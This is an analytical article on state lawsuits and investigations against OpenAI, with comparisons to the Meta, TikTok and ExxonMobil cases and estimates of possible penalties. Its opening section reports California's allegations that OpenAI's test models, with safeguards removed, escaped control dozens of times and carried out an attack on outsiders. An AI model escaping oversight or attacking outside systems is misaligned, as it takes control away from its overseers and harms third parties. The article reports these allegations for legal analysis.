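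California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC of violating the state's Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance. He says OpenAI promised the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control, but removed the models' usual protections, ignored or missed signs that they had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. He doesn't base either claim on the safety commitments OpenAI made to California when it restructured in 2025.

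California alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That information came from the company, so the state's case rests on more than public evidence. But a loss of control could mean anything from opening a prohibited web page to a break-in, and the number doesn't show how many incidents were serious.

California also says that OpenAI barely answered its subpoenas. According to Bonta, the company sent publicly available information, "self-serving blog posts", and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. But OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

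Bonta could have asked a court to enforce the subpoena instead. By suing, he gets a judge who can order OpenAI to produce documents for the whole case, but he must defend his claims before he has seen most of the evidence. Almost six months after New York issued its own subpoena, there is no public sign of such a dispute there. OpenAI may be answering New York more fully, or the two sides may be arguing in private.

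California's penalties depend heavily on how the court counts violations. Headwaters Wire reports that Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted once, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If the court counted every Californian misled about the company's safety practices, and there were a million, the total could reach $5 billion. California judges have a lot of discretion and can set a penalty below the maximum.

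A court order would probably matter more. Katz (2026) reports in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* that the state wants OpenAI to change its practices as well as pay money. In the complaint, Bonta also warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build the next generation of models. An order limiting this would be hard to write. OpenAI's engineers use AI to write code every day, so a broad definition could stop most of the company's research, while a narrow one would be easy to get around. A judge might prefer to require outside checks on the test environment, which don't depend on what the model is being trained to do.

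OpenAI replied publicly that California "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. This could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the time, but it isn't a complete defense, because courts have long held that a whole industry can be careless. OpenAI could also argue that few people choose a chatbot because of how its maker tests unreleased models, so any misleading statement about testing didn't matter to consumers. Bonta's nuisance claim avoids the second argument, since the people at risk include many who have never used ChatGPT.

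### OpenAI's defenses

No court is known to have ruled on OpenAI's main defenses in any of the ten state suits. The best guide is a 2025 decision in a private case that a Florida mother brought against Character.AI after her son's death. The company argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words and that users have a right to receive them. The federal judge, Anne Conway, wasn't prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that early stage. She also let the mother argue that the app was a defective product, as long as the claim was about the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

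OpenAI can still make a serious free speech argument. People use ChatGPT to learn, argue and write, and a court order against "sycophantic" answers would require a judge to decide which opinions a chatbot may endorse. The states can avoid most of this problem by focusing on what OpenAI said about its product, because the First Amendment doesn't protect false advertising. They can also ask for changes that don't require judging opinions, such as age checks or working alerts to parents.

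Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 law that largely protects OpenAI from liability for its advertisers' claims, probably offers it less protection for ChatGPT's own answers. The law covers information that someone else provided. Users write the posts on a social network, but OpenAI's model writes ChatGPT's answers, such as one telling someone to stop taking their medicine. The company could reply that the model only recombines what others have written, or that it was following the user's instructions. Its defense is stronger when ChatGPT quotes a web page word for word, but neither argument helps against a claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own safeguards.

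Causation is a better defense for OpenAI, at least against some of the claims. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold a company responsible for what another person deliberately does, such as a gunman's decision to shoot. They have often treated suicide the same way, unless the defendant could foresee it or had a special duty to prevent it. OpenAI can also argue that a person was already in danger before using ChatGPT, as it says of Adam Raine. The states' best answer is that OpenAI's own research and safety software show it could foresee these harms.

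This defense matters much less against deception claims, which generally don't require proof of an injury. Florida could lose the argument about the shooting and still win its claims about OpenAI's promises to parents.

Public nuisance is the least predictable claim. States used it widely, with mixed results, in lawsuits over opioid painkillers, an example that Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, mentioned when the October suits began. Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021, ruling that nuisance law didn't cover the way a company sold a lawful product. California's courts have been more receptive and made paint companies pay to remove lead paint from homes. Bonta therefore has better precedents than he would in some other states. His claim also concerns attacks on outsiders rather than the sale of a product.

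OpenAI will also point to the protections it has added since the events in these lawsuits, including ChatGPT for Teens. If a problem is over, a court may see no need for an order to end it. But judges are wary of companies that stop a practice only after being sued, because they could resume it when the case ends. New safeguards also don't cancel penalties for earlier conduct. OpenAI's pause in training its most capable models is a weak argument of this kind. According to Headwaters Wire, California says the company announced the pause on 25 September and ended it on 1 October.

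The states usually can't use the new protections to prove that the old product was defective. Most courts exclude such evidence so that companies aren't afraid to make their products safer, but courts may allow it for other purposes. For example, if OpenAI claimed that it couldn't have alerted parents in 2024, a state could show that it was doing so by 2025.

### Federal attempts to displace state law

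Congress can override state law, and AI companies would rather follow one national rule than fifty. In late 2025, lawmakers proposed adding a ban on state AI laws to the annual defense bill. A bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general objected, arguing that states must be able to use their existing laws as well as write new ones, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Congress passed the defense bill without the ban.

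The Trump administration has looked for ways to override state AI laws without Congress. Its task force can sue states over these laws, but an executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. In September 2025, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone and broadcast companies, suggested that it might use its own powers to override state AI laws. Bonta and 23 other attorneys general also opposed that (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). Neither effort is known to have blocked a state's lawsuit against OpenAI.

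Most of the states' claims would be hard to challenge anyway, because they rest on general consumer protection laws. Nebraska's design code is more open to challenge because it regulates online services. The federal children's privacy law could also limit some claims, since it bars states from imposing inconsistent liability for the same conduct. But the federal appeals court for California has held that states may apply their own laws to conduct that the federal law also forbids.

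California's suit over the break-in could be the most vulnerable to a new federal law. Bonta is effectively asking a state judge to set safety rules for testing the most advanced models, which national AI rules would also cover. A comprehensive AI bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic was still pending when he sued, according to Barmann. If it passed, whether California could continue would depend on the bill's wording, especially whether it exempted general consumer protection laws and lawsuits that states had already filed.

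## Ending the investigation: settlement, lawsuit or closure

The investigation of OpenAI could end in a settlement or a lawsuit, or the states could drop it without telling the public. The closest comparison is the multistate investigation of Instagram, which took almost five years and ended with Meta agreeing to pay up to about $18 billion. Other investigations have led to scattered lawsuits, and at least one ended in defeat for New York.

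### The possible endings

States sometimes drop an investigation without a settlement or lawsuit because their lawyers decide that the evidence is too weak or that other cases matter more. They then stop asking for documents. Some offices send the company a closing letter, but they generally don't have to announce it. OpenAI would have more reason than the states to publicize such a letter, especially while selling shares.

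If New York found problems that OpenAI was willing to fix, it could accept an assurance of discontinuance, a written promise to stop a practice. Section 63(15) of the state's Executive Law lets the attorney general accept one instead of suing, and no judge has to approve it. Companies often pay money under these agreements without admitting wrongdoing. If OpenAI later broke the promise, New York would still have to sue, but the breach would count as initial proof that OpenAI had violated the law. Many other states have a similar procedure, so other members of the coalition could sign their own versions.

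A consent judgment is stronger because it is a court order, and a company that disobeys it risks punishment for contempt. The two sides agree on the terms and ask a judge to enter them without deciding who was right. The judge checks whether the deal is "fair, reasonable and equitable" and consistent with the law and public policy, the test set out in the *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

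If negotiations fail, the states can sue together or separately. A joint suit saves money, but it usually has to be filed in federal court, which usually requires a claim under federal law. The states had such a claim against Meta under the children's privacy law, which covers children under 13. The coalition would need evidence of a similar violation by OpenAI. Without it, each state would probably have to sue in its own courts.

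Each attorney general decides whether to settle, and a state that doesn't sign keeps its claims. Florida helped lead the Instagram investigation in 2021 and sued Meta by itself in 2023. Florida and New Mexico are the only states missing from the list of 52 attorneys general who settled in 2026. Residents of a state that doesn't sign may not get the new protections, since Meta (2026) promised them only in participating states and territories.

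### Meta's 57 months

On 18 November 2021, attorneys general announced that they were investigating how Instagram affects young people. They were examining the techniques Meta used to increase "the frequency and duration of engagement", according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces Nationwide Investigation into Instagram's Impact on Young People* (2021). New York's subpoena to OpenAI covers a similar subject, user engagement and retention.

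Forty-two attorneys general sued Meta on 24 October 2023, 23 months later. Thirty-three filed a joint complaint in federal court in California, Florida filed its own federal suit, and eight sued in their own local courts. Much of the joint complaint relied on confidential material, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Bipartisan coalition of attorneys general file lawsuits against Meta* (2023), so the investigation had clearly produced evidence.

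By then Colorado and Tennessee were leading the investigation. Colorado was not among the eight leaders named in 2021, so the states leading the OpenAI investigation may also change.

The joint case reached trial on 18 August 2026, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey going first. After more than two years of negotiations, the two sides announced a deal on 26 August, while lawyers still expected to call Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to testify. The deal came 34 months after the states sued and 57 months after the investigation became public.

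Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers received the document at 6 a.m. and approved it the same day. She worried that teenagers might get around the parental controls, and asked what would happen to those whose parents couldn't or wouldn't monitor them. But she told the lawyers she would not prolong the litigation "for a tweak", according to the Daily Journal.

Reports of the settlement amount differ because they include different payments. The table's figures come from the settlement's exhibits, as added up in PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

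| Payment | Guaranteed | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Ten installments to 51 states and territories | $11.66 billion | $16.68 billion |
| The states' legal costs | $75 million | $75 million |
| An older dispute over Facebook users' data | $459 million | $459 million |
| Total | $12.19 billion | $17.21 billion |

Texas made a separate deal for more than $1 billion, which brings the most Meta could pay to roughly $18 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Meta owes about $5 billion of that only if rivals such as TikTok and YouTube accept similar limits and the richest of them make comparable payments. Gonzalez Rogers questioned how likely that was, since the rivals weren't parties to the case.

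Even the guaranteed part is very large, but Meta can afford it. One year's installment is about $1.17 billion. Meta took in $59.36 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, enough to cover that installment in less than two days.

Under the settlement, Meta must limit teenagers to two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook and block them between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent agrees otherwise. Messaging is exempt from both rules. Meta must also hide the number of likes and mute most notifications during school hours. Most of the terms last ten years, but the time limit and night block last five unless rivals adopt them too.

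The age-checking rules are the most useful for comparison with OpenAI because they limit how often Meta may mistake a teenager for an adult. If Meta uses its own method, the limit after one year is 14% for 16- and 17-year-olds and 7% for those aged 13 to 15. After two years, the limits fall to 10% and 5%. OpenAI's age prediction, with a reported miss rate of about 12%, would fail the two-year test whatever the mix of ages, because both limits are 10% or lower.

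Meta also has to treat new users as teenagers, whatever age they gave, if it hasn't assessed their age within 14 days. OpenAI promised to use the safer version of ChatGPT when unsure of someone's age, but set no deadline for assessing it.

An independent auditor will test Meta's compliance every year for five years. The auditor can take concerns directly to the attorneys general, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The court's order forbids Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features.

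Meta admitted no wrongdoing. In return for the payments and changes, the states gave up their consumer protection and children's privacy claims over the conduct alleged in the lawsuit. Families and school districts that are suing Meta can continue their cases. The states also kept some other investigations of Meta open. A letter from Colorado's attorney general lists them, but it isn't attached to the court papers.

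### New Mexico's separate case

New Mexico sued Meta by itself on 5 December 2023, six weeks after the coalition, but got to a verdict first. On 24 March 2026, a jury found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times and set the penalty at $5,000 per violation, for a total of $375 million. The judge then held a second trial, without a jury, on whether Meta's platforms were a public nuisance. On 6 August he ruled that they were and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to help repair the harm, including $420 million for treatment, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026).

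The combined $942 million comes to about $440 per resident of New Mexico, which acted alone. New York's guaranteed share of the national settlement is $789 million over ten years, or about $40 per resident, roughly one-eleventh of New Mexico's figure.

But Meta has already agreed to pay New York, while New Mexico may have to wait. Meta said it would appeal, and New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told reporters the appeal could take "months, if not years", News From The States reported. The judge also ordered new safeguards for children but set no deadline, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*. New Mexico also risked getting nothing, which the comparison leaves out because the state won.

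### TikTok, ExxonMobil and a long silence

The TikTok investigation began in March 2022 and led to separate cases. On 8 October 2024, 31 months later, more than a dozen states and the District of Columbia sued the company in their local courts, according to PBS's *States sue TikTok, saying the app is addictive* (2024). The same day, 22 attorneys general went to court in Tennessee to get evidence from TikTok for an investigation that the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Announces Escalating Efforts to Force TikTok Compliance* (2024) described as "active and ongoing". So some states thought they had enough evidence to sue while others were still trying to get it.

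TikTok has since settled Alabama's 2025 lawsuit for at least $100 million, CBS News reported in *TikTok settles Alabama lawsuit over youth safety concerns*. That settlement doesn't bind any other state.

New York's failed case against ExxonMobil is a warning for the state. Its attorney general subpoenaed the oil company in November 2015 over what it had told the public and investors about climate change. The following March, he and other attorneys general announced a coalition on climate change, and some of its members were also investigating the company. The US Virgin Islands withdrew its subpoena within months, after ExxonMobil challenged it in court. The coalition never sued ExxonMobil together. New York sued alone in October 2018, partly under section 63(12), and lost at trial in December 2019. The state had spent three years collecting documents before it sued, but the judge found that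 it had not proved that the company misled investors.

Other investigations seem to fade and then come back, so a long silence doesn't necessarily mean closure. In March 2018, 37 attorneys general demanded answers from Facebook about Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had obtained data on millions of its users. More than eight years later, the Meta settlement included a $459 million "Cambridge Settlement Amount" for complaints about sharing users' information.

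Investigations that close quietly leave few records, so a list of well-known cases makes success look more common than it is. Nobody outside the attorneys general's offices knows by how much.

### What the penalties could add up to

New York's General Business Law allows a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each violation of its rules on business practices and false advertising. As in California's suit, the total depends on what counts as one violation, which New York's law doesn't define. A violation could be each misleading statement, each person misled, or each conversation that person then had with ChatGPT.

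New York has about 9.4 times as many people as New Mexico, so as a rough example, the rate of violations in the New Mexico verdict would mean about 700,000 misled users in New York. The 20 statements and 200 conversations per user are invented.

| What counts as one violation | Number in New York | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A misleading statement | 20 | $100,000 |
| A person misled by the statements | 700,000 | $3.5 billion |
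| A conversation that one of those people had within a year | 140 million | $700 billion |

OpenAI's conduct is the same in every row, but the highest total is seven million times the lowest. OpenAI would argue for counting statements, since it made each one only once. New York could answer that every person was deceived separately, and that otherwise a company would pay no more for misleading a million people than for misleading one. Counting conversations is harder to defend, since someone who signed up because of a false claim was misled when they signed up, and probably not again in each later conversation.

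The New Mexico jury counted people, but not all the teenagers who used the platforms. The judge told jurors to count people under 18 who used the platform because they weren't properly informed of the alleged risks, or who wouldn't have used it if they had been. Instagram averaged 180,116 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in the state between 2018 and 2024, according to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). Counting all of them would have produced a penalty of about $900 million. The Washington Examiner's *Meta ordered to pay $375 million for harming children* (2026) reported that the $375 million penalty was also less than the state had asked for.

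Courts usually award much less than the theoretical maximum. The $5,000 is a ceiling, so a New York judge could choose $50, and would normally consider how serious the harm was and whether the company acted in good faith. The US Constitution also forbids excessive fines, which courts interpret as fines grossly out of proportion to the offense. A penalty of $700 billion, more than half of OpenAI's latest target valuation, would almost certainly be excessive by that standard.

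Large theoretical penalties still matter in negotiations, because a company can't be sure how a judge will count violations. The four states that took Meta to trial were seeking roughly $200 billion, according to *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026). The guaranteed settlement is 6% of that, split among 51 states and territories.

New York could also ask for more than penalties. Under section 63(12), a court can order a company to repay customers and give up profits it made illegally. OpenAI could have to refund part of what subscribers paid, but refunds wouldn't help most users much because they use the free version.

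### How long it might take, and what to watch

| Investigation | Months until the first suits | Months until an outcome | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (multistate) | 23 | 57 | Settlement during trial |
| TikTok (multistate) | 31 | No joint outcome known | Separate suits, some settled |
| ExxonMobil (New York) | 35 | 49 | New York lost |

At the same pace, the coalition would first sue OpenAI between May 2028 and May 2029, and on Meta's timetable it would settle in March 2031. Three cases are too few for a reliable forecast, and they leave out investigations that ended without a lawsuit. An assurance of discontinuance could come much sooner, particularly if OpenAI wanted to settle before it sold shares in 2027. By early December 2026 the OpenAI investigation had gone six months without news, which would have been unremarkable in any of the three cases.

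Outsiders can still look for signs of progress:

| Sign | What it would suggest | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| New York asks a court to enforce its subpoena | The investigation is active, but OpenAI is resisting | If New York doesn't, OpenAI may be cooperating or the office may have lost interest |
| OpenAI signs a tolling agreement | The states think they may have claims and want more time | These agreements are often routine, and usually become public only after a suit |
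| More states say they have joined | Interest is growing | Joining commits a state to very little |
| The prospectus mentions a threatened suit or settlement talks | The states think they have a case | Lawyers may describe a remote threat to be safe |
| A state files a complaint with passages blacked out | It has probably used OpenAI's confidential documents | The documents may have come from another investigation |

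The prospectus is probably the best of these, because OpenAI could face lawsuits if it misled investors. Before seeking a court order under section 349, New York normally has to notify the company and give it five business days to explain why the state shouldn't sue. The notice would be private, but OpenAI would have trouble justifying leaving it out of a prospectus published soon afterward.

A dispute over documents can last a long time before anyone sues. In October 2023, Minnesota's attorney general complained that TikTok had failed to provide adequate information, and the first wave of suits from that investigation came almost a year later. A court filing over documents from OpenAI would therefore show that the states were still interested, but not that a lawsuit was close.

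### How far the Meta case applies to OpenAI

Most investigations end with far smaller sums than Meta's settlement. New Jersey's attorney general, who helped lead the case, called the settlement the largest in state consumer protection outside the tobacco deals of the 1990s, according to Kerr County Lead's *Federal judge approves Meta settlement sending over $1 billion to Texas*.

The states also started with better evidence against Meta. They announced that investigation soon after news reports revealed Meta's own research linking Instagram to depression and eating disorders. The public has seen no comparable internal study showing that ChatGPT harms its users, though the subpoena could uncover one if one exists.

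Meta was also under more pressure when it settled. It had lost both parts of the New Mexico case, the second less than three weeks earlier, and its executives were testifying in California. No court is known to have ruled against OpenAI in a state's case. OpenAI's share offering might create a different kind of pressure to settle, but the company is still struggling to raise $20 billion from private investors, so it can't pay on Meta's scale as easily.

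Some of Meta's terms would suit ChatGPT, including the limits on age errors, the outside auditor and the ban on misleading safety claims. The time limit fits less well, because a user could spend two hours on ChatGPT doing homework. The Meta deal doesn't cover flattery, which is the hardest problem to write into a court order. An auditor can easily check whether an app is blocked at midnight, but before one could check whether ChatGPT is too agreeable, the states and OpenAI would have to agree on a test and a passing score.

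The Meta case could make a settlement with OpenAI quicker. New York and Colorado both signed the Meta deal, so their lawyers already have its tested wording for age checks and audits, and they no longer have a large trial to run. If they reuse that wording, most of the negotiations with OpenAI could be about sycophancy and how much the company pays.
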